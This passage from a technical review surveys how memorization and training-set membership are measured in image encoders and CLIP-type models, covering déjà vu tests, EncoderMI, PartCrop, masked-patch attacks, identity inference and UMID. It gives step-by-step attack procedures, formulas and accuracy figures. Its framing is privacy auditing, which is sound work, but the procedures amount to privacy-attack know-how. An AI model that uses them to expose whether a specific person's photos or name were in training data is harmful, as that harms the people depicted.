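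The gaps had a standard deviation of at most 0.003 across repeated random samples of the records, so there were enough records for a precise estimate. This figure does not measure how much retraining the two models would change the gaps. In a later experiment with stock photographs, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found precision and recall gaps of 0.06 for a model trained on 40 million pairs, using ten retrieved images and ten predicted objects per caption. These gaps are similar in size to those for LAION, though the data and settings differed.

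### Finding the most exposed records

The target model revealed little about the average record. Jayaraman and colleagues also measured the area between the two models' recall distributions, which equals the difference in average recall. For the models trained on 50 million pairs, it was 0.012 with the ImageNet search and 0.020 with the LAION search, so the target model recovered only one or two more objects per hundred than the other model.

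Some records revealed far more than this. Jayaraman and colleagues ranked the training captions by the distance between each caption's embedding and the nearest public image, assuming that a very close match is a sign of memorization. For the models trained on 10 million pairs, the precision and recall gaps could exceed 0.3 among the ten highest-ranked records. With so few records, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. However, an outsider could make the same ranking without knowing what the pictures contained.

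Ranking records by how many objects the target model correctly predicted produced even larger gaps. An outsider couldn't do this without already having the answers. The ranking also favours records where the target model guessed correctly by chance, so part of the gap would appear even without memorization. It is useful for finding records to inspect by hand, but it exaggerates how exposed they are.

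### Duplicates and missed details

Duplicates can distort the result. The test overstates memorization if a training picture also appears in the public set, because the search can find the picture itself. It understates memorization if the picture appears in both A and B, because the reference model has then been trained on it too. Jayaraman and colleagues removed near-duplicates from LAION, which left 220 million pairs to draw from. In their stock photograph collection, many different images had exactly the same caption. They kept one image per caption, which reduced the collection from 239 million pairs to about 103 million.

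Errors by the object detector are less of a problem if they are consistent, because the comparison still works as long as the original picture and the retrieved images get the same wrong label. For example, the detector often labelled polar bears as jaguarundis, a kind of wild cat, but it made the same mistake for both models.

However, the detector can't report anything outside its list of categories. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision-Language Models* deals only with objects, and *Captured by Captions* (2025) criticizes this approach for ignoring spatial relationships and visual patterns. If a model had memorized who was standing next to whom in a photograph, counting people and chairs would not reveal it. Someone assessing that risk would need labels for the relationship.

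The background test has similar limits. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) objects that the test requires labelled data similar to the training set, although self-supervised learning is meant to work without labels. The test also relies on crops, which some training methods don't use, and assumes that each picture belongs to one category. A low score for an encoder trained without crops may only mean that the test measured the wrong kind of association.

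*MultiMem* (2026) examined models that handle more than images and text, such as AudioCLIP, which combines both with sound. It found that a score covering all three measured memorization more accurately than scores covering two at a time. A developer who runs only the caption test on such a model could miss information that it retained from the sound.

### What the two-model test costs

The test leaves less data for training each model, because the developer has to keep the records in A out of the reference model and those in B out of the target model. A hospital with 20,000 scans would have at most 10,000 for each model, and fewer if it also set some aside for the search. If it then released a model trained on all 20,000, the test result would describe a different model. This can matter because Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that released models generally memorized less than versions trained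 on part of the data.

Training the reference model also roughly doubles the computation. Jayaraman and colleagues used 256 graphics processors, and training on 50 million pairs took about ten days, or around 2,560 processor-days, for a reference model that has no use after the test. Someone who only has a released model usually can't run the test, because they have neither the training data nor a matching reference model. Kokhlikyan and colleagues developed a one-model test for this situation, which replaces the reference model with a simpler predictor.

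The results also depend on what the outsider already has. Both versions of the test start with an exact part of the training record, either an unaltered crop of the image or the original caption. Someone who finds a cropped photograph on social media may have a resized or compressed copy, and someone who knows what a picture was about may not know its exact caption. A developer can repeat the test with altered crops or reworded captions to see how much could be recovered from them.

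Jayaraman and colleagues point out that an attacker would need a lot of background information to repeat their procedure, including the training data and two models, only one of which was trained on the record. An outsider needs much less information to make a guess. With the caption, the target model and a collection of public images, they can retrieve the nearest images and see what those have in common. Without a reference model, the outsider can't tell whether the guess reflects memorization or correlation, but a correct guess may harm the person in the picture either way.

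## Measuring memorization in a released model without retraining

Someone assessing a released model rarely has a matching reference model, and even the developer may not have one if it trained the released model on all the available data. Jayaraman and colleagues left this problem for later work, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues addressed it with the one-model test. The test still targets the released model, but it replaces the reference model with an estimate of dataset-level correlation that takes less compute. The estimate comes from a classifier for image encoders and from an existing text model for CLIP-type models.

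### Why the reference need not be a second encoder

Under the déjà vu definition, a correct guess counts as memorization only if it differs from the most likely label for the background v, argmax over t′ of Pr(t′ | v). That label depends on the data and not on any trained model, so a tester can use any method that estimates it well.

The leave-one-out definition requires retraining, because it depends on what the model would guess if it were trained without the photograph. Suppose a crop of a photograph shows a basketball court, and an encoder retrained without that photograph no longer associates the court with a ball. The leave-one-out definition counts the photograph as memorized because its presence changed the guess, but the déjà vu definition does not, because "basketball" is the most likely label for such a background.

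Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue that the two definitions should still give similar overall shares of memorized pictures. Every déjà vu memorized picture has a label other than the most likely one, so the share of such pictures cannot exceed the error rate of the model's guesses on new pictures. The share under the other definition cannot exceed the leave-one-out error, which is how often a model is wrong about a picture after retraining without it. According to learning theory, these two error rates should be close for models that generalize well. But the error rates are only upper limits on the shares, and they are high because most guesses from ImageNet backgrounds are wrong, so they don't show that the shares themselves are close.

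### The test for image encoders

The test has five steps:

1. Divide ImageNet into 300,000 pictures for training the reference, 300,000 for measuring memorization and 500,000 for the neighbour search.
2. Train the reference to predict the label of the missing object from background crops of the first 300,000 pictures.
3. For each test picture, use the released encoder to guess the label from the background crop, as in the two-model test, with the 500,000 pictures as the search set.
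4. Give the same crop to the reference.
5. Count the picture as memorized if the encoder's guess is right and the reference's guess is wrong.

The test pictures must be in the released model's training set but not in the reference model's. Otherwise the reference model could memorize them too and hide the released model's memorization. A tester can train the reference model on other pictures from the released model's training set, which makes the test possible for encoders trained on all of ImageNet. One reference model per dataset is enough to test every encoder trained on that dataset.

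For such encoders, the 500,000 search pictures are also training pictures, whereas in the two-model test neither model had trained on the search set. An outsider who searches a different collection may therefore recover more or less than the published results suggest.

One of the two kinds of reference Kokhlikyan and colleagues tried is a ResNet50, a standard image-classification network, which they trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors. They used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to limit overfitting. With a very large training set, training even this classifier can take as much compute as training a second encoder.

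The cheaper alternative is a naive Bayes classifier, which only needs counts. Software called Grounded-SAM tags the contents of each crop, for example "water" or "pole", and the tester keeps the few most probable tags. The classifier then scores each label t as

P(t | tags) = P(t) × ∏ₖ P(oₖ | t) / P(oₖ),

where P(t) is the share of pictures with label t, P(oₖ) is the share of all crops with tag oₖ, and P(oₖ | t) is the share among crops from pictures with label t. A tag raises a label's score if it is more common with that label than in general.

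Here is an example with invented counts. The reference has 300 training pictures in each of 1,000 categories, so P(t) is 0.001 for every label. "Water" appears in 30,000 of the 300,000 crops (10%) and "pole" in 6,000 (2%).

| Label | Crops with "water" | Crops with "pole" | Score for "water" alone | Score for "water" and "pole" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gondola | 240 of 300 | 90 of 300 | 0.0080 | 0.1200 |
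| Pelican | 285 of 300 | 30 of 300 | 0.0095 | 0.0475 |
| Black swan | 270 of 300 | 3 of 300 | 0.0090 | 0.0045 |

The starting value for "gondola" is 0.001. The tag "water" multiplies it by 0.8/0.1 = 8 and "pole" by 0.3/0.02 = 15, which gives 0.001 × 8 × 15 = 0.12. A crop with both tags therefore gets the guess "gondola". If the picture shows a gondola, the example counts as correlation in this test, whatever the encoder guesses.

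For a crop of the black swan photograph tagged only "water", the best guess is "pelican", by a narrow margin. If most of the images the encoder places nearest to the crop show black swans, the test counts the photograph as memorized.

The formula treats tags as independent pieces of evidence. "Sea" and "water" usually appear together, so when a crop has both, the formula counts nearly the same evidence twice. The scores are therefore poor estimates of probability, although the label with the highest score can still be correct.

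### The test for CLIP-type models

For captions, Kokhlikyan and colleagues use GTE, a text embedding model that gives similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. The tester embeds the caption of a training picture with GTE and finds the most similar captions in a public set of image-caption pairs. An object detector then lists the objects in the images paired with those captions. The reference predicts that the missing picture contains every object found in any of them.

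This requires no training. By comparison, training one CLIP-type model on 40 million stock photographs took 32 graphics processors about ten days.

For the picture of healthy fruits, GTE recovered 12 of the 44 objects, close to the 10 that the second CLIP-type model had found. For another training picture, captioned "Floating lunch in pool at Phuket", the target model recovered 25 of 37 objects and GTE recovered none. For a living room whose caption listed most of the furniture, the target model recovered 39 of 41 objects and GTE recovered 16. These examples illustrate the test but do not show how often such gaps occur.

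The tester can search with the target model in two ways. A caption-to-image search compares the caption's embedding with those of public images, as the two-model test does. A caption-to-caption search compares the caption's embedding with those of public captions, then looks at the images paired with the closest captions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out searches that start from an image because the outsider does not have the original image.

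### Results for image encoders

In the test that needs no retraining, VICReg and Barlow Twins memorized more than DINO. Meehan and colleagues had found the same order with a two-model test, in which VICReg scored 33.2 percentage points, Barlow Twins 30.5, and DINO 14.5. This agreement suggests that the test without retraining can at least rank training methods.

The published versions of these encoders had lower scores than versions that Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested after training on 300,000 pictures, but had still memorized some pictures. For one background crop, VICReg gave the correct label, "shopping cart", while the ResNet50 and naive Bayes both gave wrong ones. In the five pictures that VICReg had memorized most strongly, the background had no clear connection to the object, and some were unusual pictures for ImageNet, which fits CNIL's warning about rare records.

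### Results for CLIP-type models

Kokhlikyan and colleagues first compared the two tests on a model trained on 40 million stock photographs, then applied the one-model test to a published CLIP-type model trained on YFCC15M, a set of about 15 million image-caption pairs. The table gives the population precision and recall gaps (PPG and PRG) with ten neighbours and ten predicted objects per caption.

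| Target model | Reference | Target's search | PPG | PRG |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stock photographs, 40 million pairs | Second CLIP-type model | Caption to image | 0.055 | 0.056 |
| Stock photographs, 40 million pairs | GTE | Caption to caption | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Stock photographs, 40 million pairs | GTE | Caption to image | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Published model, YFCC15M | GTE | Caption to caption | 0.071 | 0.071 |
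| Published model, YFCC15M | GTE | Caption to image | 0.143 | 0.142 |

With a caption-to-caption search, the one-model gaps of about 0.07 are close to the two-model gaps of about 0.06. The published model also scores about 0.07. However, with the caption-to-image search that the two-model test uses, the one-model gaps for the stock photograph model are a third to a half larger than the two-model gaps, and the published model's gaps are about 0.14.

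The settings can matter even more. When the tester retrieves 100 neighbours and predicts every object in them, the two-model precision gap is 0.054, while the one-model precision gap is 0.190 or 0.218, depending on the search. This is probably because the list of predicted objects grows with every retrieved image. GTE and a CLIP-type model retrieve different kinds of images, so their lists may grow and lose precision at different rates even without memorization. Two CLIP-type models trained in the same way should lose precision at about the same rate, so most of this effect cancels out in the two-model gap.

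An assessor should therefore fix the search method, the number of neighbours and the number of predicted objects before looking at the results, and report all three. Readers need those settings to compare a gap of 0.07 with one from another test.

The published CLIP-type model's gaps were similar to those of the stock photograph model with one search and almost twice as large with the other. The two models were trained on different collections, so these results don't show whether published models memorize more or less than versions trained on part of the data, or how training-set size affects memorization.

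### Totals and single records

Second encoders agree on only about 40% of individual pictures, and agreement is also low for the ResNet50 and naive Bayes references. Most of the references still had similar overall accuracy, and the same five categories were easiest to predict from the background whether the guess came from neighbours, the ResNet50 or naive Bayes.

Two reference models can give the same estimate of how many pictures an encoder memorized but disagree about which ones. Suppose a released encoder correctly labels 280 of 1,000 pictures, and two reference models each label 100 correctly, with only 40 in common. Either reference gives an estimate of 280 − 100 = 180 memorized pictures. But each correctly labels 60 pictures that the other gets wrong, so the choice of reference can change whether up to 120 pictures are counted as memorized.

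Kokhlikyan and colleagues also looked at pictures that VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO models had all labelled correctly without training on them, which is good evidence of correlation. The ResNet50 labelled only 58% of these pictures correctly, and the best version of naive Bayes 59%. A one-model test would count the roughly 40% that each missed as memorized whenever the released encoder labelled them correctly. The ResNet50 labelled 86% of the most strongly correlated pictures correctly, but the published percentages suggest that this group had only 37 pictures.

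Caption tests have the same problem. One stock photograph, captioned "buddha bowl on wood background", contained 20 objects. A CLIP-type model that had not trained on the picture recovered 19 of them, including chickpeas and broccoli, presumably because it had learned what such bowls contain. GTE recovered only two. With GTE as the reference, a target model that recovered 19 objects would seem to have memorized the picture. Using GTE could also hide some memorization. For a caption about colourful spices, GTE recovered 29 of 38 objects, while the CLIP-type model recovered only eight.

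A result from a one-model test is therefore weak evidence in a dispute about one person's photograph. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using the two kinds of test together. An assessor without a second encoder can at least combine the ResNet50 with naive Bayes, although both could make the same errors.

### Checking the reference on held-out records

The two-model test relies on the two models being interchangeable, but an encoder and a classifier are not, nor are a CLIP-type model and GTE. A released model may do better than the model it is compared with because it has learned more about the subject, rather than because it has memorized its training data.

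The same problem arises with language models. *TRAP* (2026) argues that the choice of reference determines which kind of advantage counts as memorization. If the reference is a general language model, knowledge of ordinary grammar cancels out, but knowledge of a specialist field can be mistaken for memorization. Its measure avoids this by using two matching models trained on random halves of the data, as the original déjà vu tests did.

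An assessor who can't train a second model can estimate the error from held-out records. This means running the whole one-model test again on pictures that neither the released model nor the reference used in training, such as ImageNet's validation pictures. Any advantage that the released model has on them cannot come from memorizing them. The corrected estimate is

(target accuracy − reference accuracy on training pictures) − (target accuracy − reference accuracy on held-out pictures).

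If the encoder beats the classifier by nine percentage points on training pictures and by four on held-out ones, the difference of about five points is evidence of memorization. The held-out pictures must resemble the training pictures, or subtracting their score will also include other differences between the two groups. For a web-trained model, it may be hard to find similar pictures that were certainly not in the training set.

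The uncorrected test can also understate memorization, because the ResNet50 may beat the encoder on held-out pictures. Unlike the encoder, the ResNet50 is trained specifically to predict objects from backgrounds.

### Does a larger training set help?

The published image encoders, trained on about 1.28 million pictures, scored lower than the versions trained on 300,000. This seems to conflict with the 2023 experiments, in which VICReg's score hardly changed between 100,000 and 500,000 pictures.

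Both results can be true. The effect might appear only above 500,000 images, or it might have another cause. Meehan and colleagues kept the training settings the same as they changed the dataset size, while a published model may differ from a subset model in other ways. They also found that changing a constant in the training loss could sharply change the déjà vu score with little effect on the encoder's usefulness. The score also depends on which part of the model is tested. For VICReg, comparing a published backbone with a projector from a smaller experiment would show a large drop even if both models had memorized the same amount.

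The number of passes through the data is a less likely explanation for VICReg, because Meehan and colleagues used 1,000 passes at every dataset size, the same number as in the original VICReg paper.

Newer work on image classifiers also gives reason to doubt that size alone offers protection. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) measured how many passes a network needed to reach 95% accuracy on its training set. The tasks included randomly assigned labels, which a network can only learn by memorizing them. The number of passes fell as the dataset grew, following

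t₉₅(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training pictures and a and b are constants fitted to the results. With invented values of a = 10 and b = 1,000,000, a network would need 20 passes for 100,000 pictures but only 11 for a million. If encoders behave in a similar way, a developer who enlarges the dataset but keeps the same number of passes gives the model at least as much opportunity to memorize each picture. This would fit the flat scores from 2023, though fitting labels is a different task from linking a background to an object.

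The results for CLIP-type models are the opposite. Jayaraman and colleagues trained for 200 passes at each size, and the gaps fell steadily as the training set grew from one million to 50 million pairs. That is a fifty-fold increase, compared with five-fold in the VICReg experiment.

A developer can't assume that a large training set has kept memorization low, and should measure memorization in the model they plan to release. A larger training set can lower the share of records memorized and still raise the number. If the set grows from 300,000 to 1.28 million pictures, the share has to fall by more than three-quarters before the number falls.

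### Data the tester still needs

The one-model test avoids retraining the encoder, but it requires pictures known to be in the training set. An outsider can get these for a model trained on ImageNet, but usually not for one trained on a company's private collection.

Measuring memorization without retraining also requires labelled data similar to the model's training data. The ResNet50 and naive Bayes reference models need the correct label for every training crop, although a second self-supervised encoder can learn without labels. A caption test needs a public set of similar image-caption pairs and an object detector that recognizes the objects in the images.

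The hospital with 20,000 chest scans could use this test on its actual release to find out whether part of a scan reveals a pacemaker. It would use some patients' scans to train a classifier, other patients' scans to measure memorization and the rest for the search. But a classifier trained on a few thousand scans may miss real correlations, and the test would then count those as memorization. The hospital can check for this by training the classifier on a quarter, half and all of the available scans. If accuracy still rises between half and all, the memorization estimate is probably too high.

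Some newer encoders would suit the test, although there seem to be no published one-model results for them. Siméoni and colleagues describe Franca as the best self-supervised model trained on open data. Outsiders can obtain its training images but would still need labels for them to run the test.

DINOv3's training data include ImageNet, so a tester already has labelled pictures from the training set. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026), which presents a newer encoder trained on the same data, reports that both models use ImageNet for 10% of training batches. The other batches come from the main collection of 1,689 million web pictures. If all batches are the same size, training uses each ImageNet picture nearly 150 times as often as the average web picture. A one-model test on ImageNet would therefore probably overstate the risk for a typical Instagram photograph in the training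 set. To estimate that risk directly, the tester would need a labelled sample of the web pictures, which would be easier for Meta to provide than for an outsider to collect.

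## Testing whether a record was in the training set

A membership test checks whether a particular record was in the training set. An insurer could run one on an applicant's chest scan, or a photographer could run one on pictures they suspect a company used to train a model. The déjà vu tests, by contrast, start from records that the tester already knows were in the training set.

Membership tests began with classifiers, which output a confidence score for each label. A classifier is often more confident about a picture from its training set than about a similar new one, so unusually high confidence is a sign of membership. An encoder outputs an embedding, without labels or confidence scores. In *EncoderMI*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) treated the embedding as a list of confidence scores. This test was between 49.5% and 50.7% accurate on equal numbers of members and non-members, where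 guessing gives 50%. When they trained a classifier on top of the encoder and tested that instead, accuracy was at most 55%.

The more successful tests give the encoder a task close to the one it was trained on and check whether it does unusually well on the record in question. The right test therefore depends on how the developer trained the encoder.

### Comparing altered copies of an image

Liu and colleagues designed EncoderMI for encoders trained to match views. Their main target was MoCo, which resembles SimCLR but takes its wrong matches from a stored queue of earlier images. In their experiments, training pulled the views of each training picture together 1,600 times. The views of a new picture also end up fairly close together, because the encoder has learned to ignore changes in cropping and colour. But the encoder was never trained on that picture, so if the encoder has overfitted,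 the new picture's views form a looser cluster.

To judge whether a cluster is unusually tight, the tester needs examples from known members and non-members. Liu and colleagues get these examples from a shadow model, which is an imitation of the target that the tester trains. The method has six steps:

1. Collect 20,000 pictures, ideally similar to the target's training data, and split them into two halves.
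2. Train a shadow encoder on one half. These pictures are the shadow members, and the rest are shadow non-members.
3. Make ten altered copies of each picture by random cropping, flipping and colour changes, then embed the copies with the shadow encoder.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair of copies. Ten copies make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs.
5. Sort each picture's 45 similarities from highest to lowest, and train a small classifier to distinguish the lists of members from those of non-members.
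6. Make ten copies of the picture in question, embed them with the target encoder, and give the sorted similarities to the classifier.

A simpler version averages the 45 similarities and classifies the picture as a member if the average is above a threshold. Suppose shadow members average 0.94, shadow non-members average 0.88, and a threshold of 0.91 separates them best. A picture with an average of 0.93 would then count as a member.

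On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, the test was right 86.6% of the time with the average and 91.4% with the sorted list. The list probably helps when a crop misses the main object. One such crop among the ten copies lowers nine of the 45 similarities, which lowers the average, but the list still gives the classifier the other 36 high values.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the tester knew about the target's training data, architecture and training method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 categories, the test was 96.5% accurate when the tester knew all three, 94.1% when they knew only the training method, and 88.7% when they knew none. Keeping these details secret therefore gives a developer little protection from this attack.

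These conditions favoured the attack, because each target encoder had only 10,000 training pictures and accuracy fell as the training set grew. Even the best CIFAR-10 result, with 90.1% precision and 93.5% recall, implies a false-positive rate of about 10%. If an insurer used a test with that error rate on 1,000 applicants who had never attended the HIV clinic, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Liu and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAI's published CLIP encoder, but they had to guess which pictures were members, so that result is harder to interpret.

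EncoderMI's accuracy varied widely in later tests. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* reports about 50% on encoders trained with the first version of MoCo, the version Liu and colleagues had used. Those encoders were trained on 20,000 pictures for 2,000 passes, and doubling the training set seems unlikely to explain a drop from 91% to chance. With a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained with the third version of MoCo, the same attack reached about 95%. EncoderMI's accuracy on one encoder is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on encoders trained with other settings.

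### Using the length of the embedding

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* shows that an embedding's length can also reveal membership. In an encoder trained with MoCo v2, the embeddings of training pictures were shorter on average than those of new pictures, and the gap persisted as training continued.

The attack calculates the length

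L = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + v_d²),

where v₁ to v_d are the numbers in the embedding. The tester measures L for some pictures known to be members, and for pictures of random noise, which stand in for non-members. They fit a bell curve to each group, then check which curve is higher at the length of the picture in question.

Suppose the known members have an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise pictures have an average of 14 with a standard deviation of 2. A picture with a length of 11 counts as a member. A picture with a length of 12, halfway between the averages, counts as a non-member because the wider non-member curve is more than twice as high there.

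This attack needs no shadow model and only one query per picture, compared with ten for EncoderMI. However, the tester must already have some records from the training set, which a developer has but an insurer usually doesn't. The main trials used 2,000 such records.

On ResNet-50 encoders trained for the experiment, EncoderMI's accuracy was about 50% for the first version of MoCo, 72% to 77% for the second, and 91% to 98% for the third. The paper concludes that encoders with more useful embeddings leak more, but its results suggest that this is only part of the explanation. With a smaller network, EncoderMI's accuracy rose from 59% to 75% between the second and third versions, while the encoder's accuracy at classifying new pictures stayed at about 52%.

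The attack also worked on encoders that MoCo's developers released. Accuracy reached 78% on the second version and 67% on the third, depending on the measure of length. However, the published comparison of lengths for the second version used non-members from a different dataset, so some of the gap in length may come from differences between the datasets.

The paper also lists true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be useful for a privacy assessment. However, in its detailed results for three attacks, each rate matches precision / (1 − precision) × 0.1% to within rounding. The rates therefore seem to be calculated from overall precision, and an assessor should not treat them as measurements at a strict threshold.

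### Encoders trained to fill in missing patches

EncoderMI has little to detect in a masked autoencoder, because training doesn't teach the encoder to give two views of a picture similar embeddings. *Membership Inference Attack Against Masked Image Modeling* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) tested an adapted version in which the ten copies of a picture each had different patches hidden. It was right only 50% to 51% of the time.

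Their own attack hides 75% of the picture and measures the model's error in restoring it. Training reduced this error on the training pictures, so a small error suggests that the picture was in the training set.

Developers usually release the encoder without its decoder, so the attacker has to make a replacement:

1. Collect pictures similar to the training data, and train a shadow encoder and decoder on half of them.
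2. Measure the restoration error on both halves, and choose the threshold that best separates them.
3. Attach the shadow decoder to the released encoder, and train the decoder a little further while keeping the encoder fixed.
4. Hide patches of the picture in question, restore them, and flag the picture if the error is below the threshold.

For the smallest encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a picture counted as a member of the training set if it was restored with a mean squared error below 0.0022.

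On encoders that Li and colleagues trained themselves, the attack's accuracy was between 68% and 73% for a network with 86 million parameters, and between 83% and 89% for one with 632 million. Longer training also increased accuracy. For the smallest network on CIFAR-10, it rose from 52% after 100 passes through the data to 73% after 500.

Accuracy also depended on how much of each picture was hidden during training. On CIFAR-10, it was 52% when 10% of each picture was hidden and 76% when 90% was hidden. This is probably because small gaps are easy to fill from their surroundings, even in a new picture, so memory gives little advantage. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, accuracy varied only between 69% and 74%.

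The attacker needs the encoder's weights and, in the main experiments, the share of patches hidden during training. Replacing the decoder with one of a different depth reduced accuracy only slightly for the smallest encoder but could reduce accuracy from 89% to 76% for the largest. Li and colleagues did not test encoders trained on ImageNet because training them would have taken too much time and computing power.

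### Testing without the training recipe

An outsider may not know whether an encoder learned by matching views of an image or by filling in missing patches. *A Unified and Scalable Membership Inference Method for Visual Self-supervised Encoder* (Zhu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) introduces PartCrop, a test for this situation. It relies on the ability to recognize parts of objects, which both kinds of encoder learn.

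In one test, researchers cut the muzzle out of a picture of a dog and compared its embedding with the encoder's output at each location in the full picture. The similarity fell off more steeply from the best-matching locations to the others when the picture was in the training set than when it was new.

PartCrop measures this without anyone having to find the muzzle:

1. Pass the whole picture through the encoder and keep the separate embedding for each location.
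2. Cut out 128 random crops, each covering 8% to 20% of the picture, and embed them.
3. Compare each crop with every location, and convert the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. Measure how far these shares are from an even spread, and how far they are from a set of randomly generated values.
5. Sort the resulting 256 numbers and give them to a classifier trained on members and non-members.

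For the even spread, the distance is

distance = Σⱼ (1/N) · log[(1/N) / vⱼ],

where N is the number of locations and vⱼ is the share at location j. With four locations and shares of 0.25 each, the distance is 0. With shares of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, it is about 0.43. A list with many large distances suggests that the encoder responds sharply to the picture's parts.

The table compares PartCrop with EncoderMI on encoders trained on three sets of small pictures. MAE is the masked autoencoder.

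| Encoder | PartCrop accuracy | EncoderMI accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| MoCo | 74–79% | 57–62% |
| MAE | 58–66% | 50–53% |
| DINO | 56–61% | 56–66% |

EncoderMI did better than PartCrop on DINO for two of the three datasets, so an assessor who knows how an encoder was trained should still try a test designed for that training method.

PartCrop needs less knowledge of the training method, but these results assume that the tester knows half of the training set. A developer can easily meet this condition by training the classifier on some members and testing it on others. An outsider could instead train an encoder on a public dataset and use it as a shadow model. When Zhu and colleagues tried this with mismatched datasets, accuracy was 52% to 57% for MAE and DINO and 53% to 79% for MoCo. The test also needs the embedding for each location, which someone with the weights can obtain but a service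 may not provide.

Overall accuracy can greatly understate the risk to a small group of training pictures. On a VICReg encoder, for example, PartCrop was right only 55.3% of the time because it found just 14% of the members. But its precision was 80.6%, which implies that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of non-members. Meehan and colleagues had also found strong déjà vu memorization in VICReg, although with different training data, so a low score on a membership test does not rule out attribute inference.

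Zhu and colleagues then tested encoders trained on ImageNet, using published weights where they could. They drew the non-members from ImageNet's validation images, which makes the comparison fairer than one between two datasets. PartCrop reached 66.0% on a MoCo encoder trained on about 1.3 million images, but 51.4% on one trained on about 13 million.

The effect of training-set size varied by method. As the training set grew from 1% of ImageNet to the full set, the attack became more accurate on MoCo and less accurate on MAE. On DINO, it first improved and then got worse. Larger encoders generally leaked more when the training set stayed the same.

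The ImageNet experiments also show that a faulty attack can make a model look safe. Changing the width or depth of PartCrop's classifier could reduce the attack's accuracy on MoCo to exactly 50%. The improved PartCrop-v2 reached 66.2% on the same encoder after Zhu and colleagues changed the classifier's activation function and added a step that keeps its internal values at a stable scale. Before reporting that an encoder resists an attack, an assessor should check that the attack succeeds on an encoder known to leak, such as one deliberately overfitted to a few thousand pictures.

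### Looking for a person in a CLIP-type model

All the tests described so far require the picture itself. With a CLIP-type model, a tester can instead check whether any pictures of a person appeared in training with that person's name, which Hintersdorf and colleagues call identity inference. In their celebrity experiment, the test flagged a person if the model predicted the correct name for at least one of 21 phrases.

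This attack needs no shadow model and no known members. The tester only needs to see how well each photograph matches each name, which a service might reveal even if it keeps the weights private. The photographs can be new, because the tester is checking for a learned link between a face and a name.

Hintersdorf and colleagues trained the models for the celebrity experiment themselves. They also tested three models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on 400 million image-text pairs and released. For these models, they chose people whose names appeared in fewer than 300 captions. With 30 photographs per person, the test identified more than 69% of them. On the largest model, it identified about three in five of the people with only 25 to 50 pictures in the training data. It also identified more people overall on that model than on the smaller two, although model size made no clear difference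 in the controlled experiments.

Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that false positives should be very rare, because a model picking randomly from 1,000 names would have a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one for two photographs in a row. This calculation assumes that the guesses are independent, but a model that wrongly links a face to a name may repeat the mistake for every photograph of that person.

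A more cautious calculation treats each phrase as a single guess. With 21 independent phrases and 1,000 equally likely names, the chance of at least one correct name is

1 − 0.999²¹ ≈ 2.1%.

This is close to the false-positive rate of just under 2% in the controlled experiments. If the person's apparent age, sex and ethnicity made only 100 of the names plausible, the chance would rise to about 19%. The phrases are similar, so the true figure would probably be lower. A tester can reduce the risk by filling the list with names that suit the person and by requiring several correct phrases.

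### Searching with a name alone

UMID, an attack by Cheng and colleagues, uses only a name instead of photographs, but it requires the model's weights. In the published settings, it starts from 100 random images and adjusts each one 1,000 times to bring it closer to the name.

UMID then calculates two numbers from the final image embeddings v₁ to v_n. The first is their average cosine similarity to the name's text embedding. The second is their variability,

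D² = (1/n) Σᵢ |vᵢ − v̄|²,

where v̄ is the average of the final embeddings. If every embedding has a length of 1, this equals 1 − |v̄|². When all the runs end at the same point, D² is 0. With two runs that end at right angles to each other, it is 0.5. If the model has learned a particular face for the name, similarity should be high and variability low.

The tester runs the same procedure on 100 gibberish strings and trains four anomaly detectors on the results to determine what counts as unusual. UMID flags a name if at least three of the detectors classify it as unusual.

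Cheng and colleagues trained every target model from scratch. They started from a set of about three million image-text pairs, added pictures of 100 celebrities, and kept another 100 celebrities out as non-members. Each added celebrity had either one picture or 75. These are the results with text-only queries:

| Image encoder | Accuracy, one picture | Accuracy, 75 pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 90% |
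| ResNet-50x4, a larger version | 94% | 95% |
| ViT-B/32, a vision transformer | 68% | 69% |

Even on the ResNets, false positives were common. UMID wrongly flagged about 16% of the non-members for ResNet-50 with one picture per person, judging from the published precision and recall. Cheng and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3.2% at a true-positive rate of 90% in a separate trial where only 10% of the people were members.

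A weak UMID result is poor evidence that a vision transformer has not learned to link a name with a face. UMID found 64% of the members on the vision transformer, and Cheng and colleagues attribute this weaker signal to better generalization. But when Hintersdorf and colleagues trained the same type of transformer on similar data, also with 75 pictures per celebrity, identity inference found more than 95% of the members.

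The comparison with older attacks also needs care. On the transformer, UMID's text-only version was slightly less accurate than a rival method that uses one image, although the paper describes UMID as better than all the older attacks. The paper tested identity inference with only three photographs per person, while the original experiments used up to 30.

It is also surprising that UMID detected people with 75 training pictures hardly more easily than people with one. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that UMID can detect minimal exposure. But in Hintersdorf and colleagues' experiments, extra training pictures made a person much easier to identify. If UMID measures the same learned link, its signal should probably also grow with the number of pictures. To test whether it does measure that link, an auditor could train a model without either group of celebrities and check whether UMID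 still separates them.

The reported time of about 0.6 seconds per name seems too short for 100 starts of 1,000 adjustments each, so an auditor should time a few names before planning a large search.

### Generative vision-language models

A generative vision-language model outputs text, so a tester can examine its answers as well as its embeddings. A tester with the weights can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each word. The model assigns no probability to the picture because it only generates text, so the tester has to judge whether a picture was in the training set by how it affects the answers or the model's internal embeddings.

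The tester also has to specify which training set they mean. A developer may take an image encoder trained on one collection, connect it to a language model using a second, and fine-tune the result on a third. A photograph could be in the first collection but not in the other two.

Attacks from 2025 and 2026 use several kinds of signal. Each has an innocent explanation that a tester needs to rule out.

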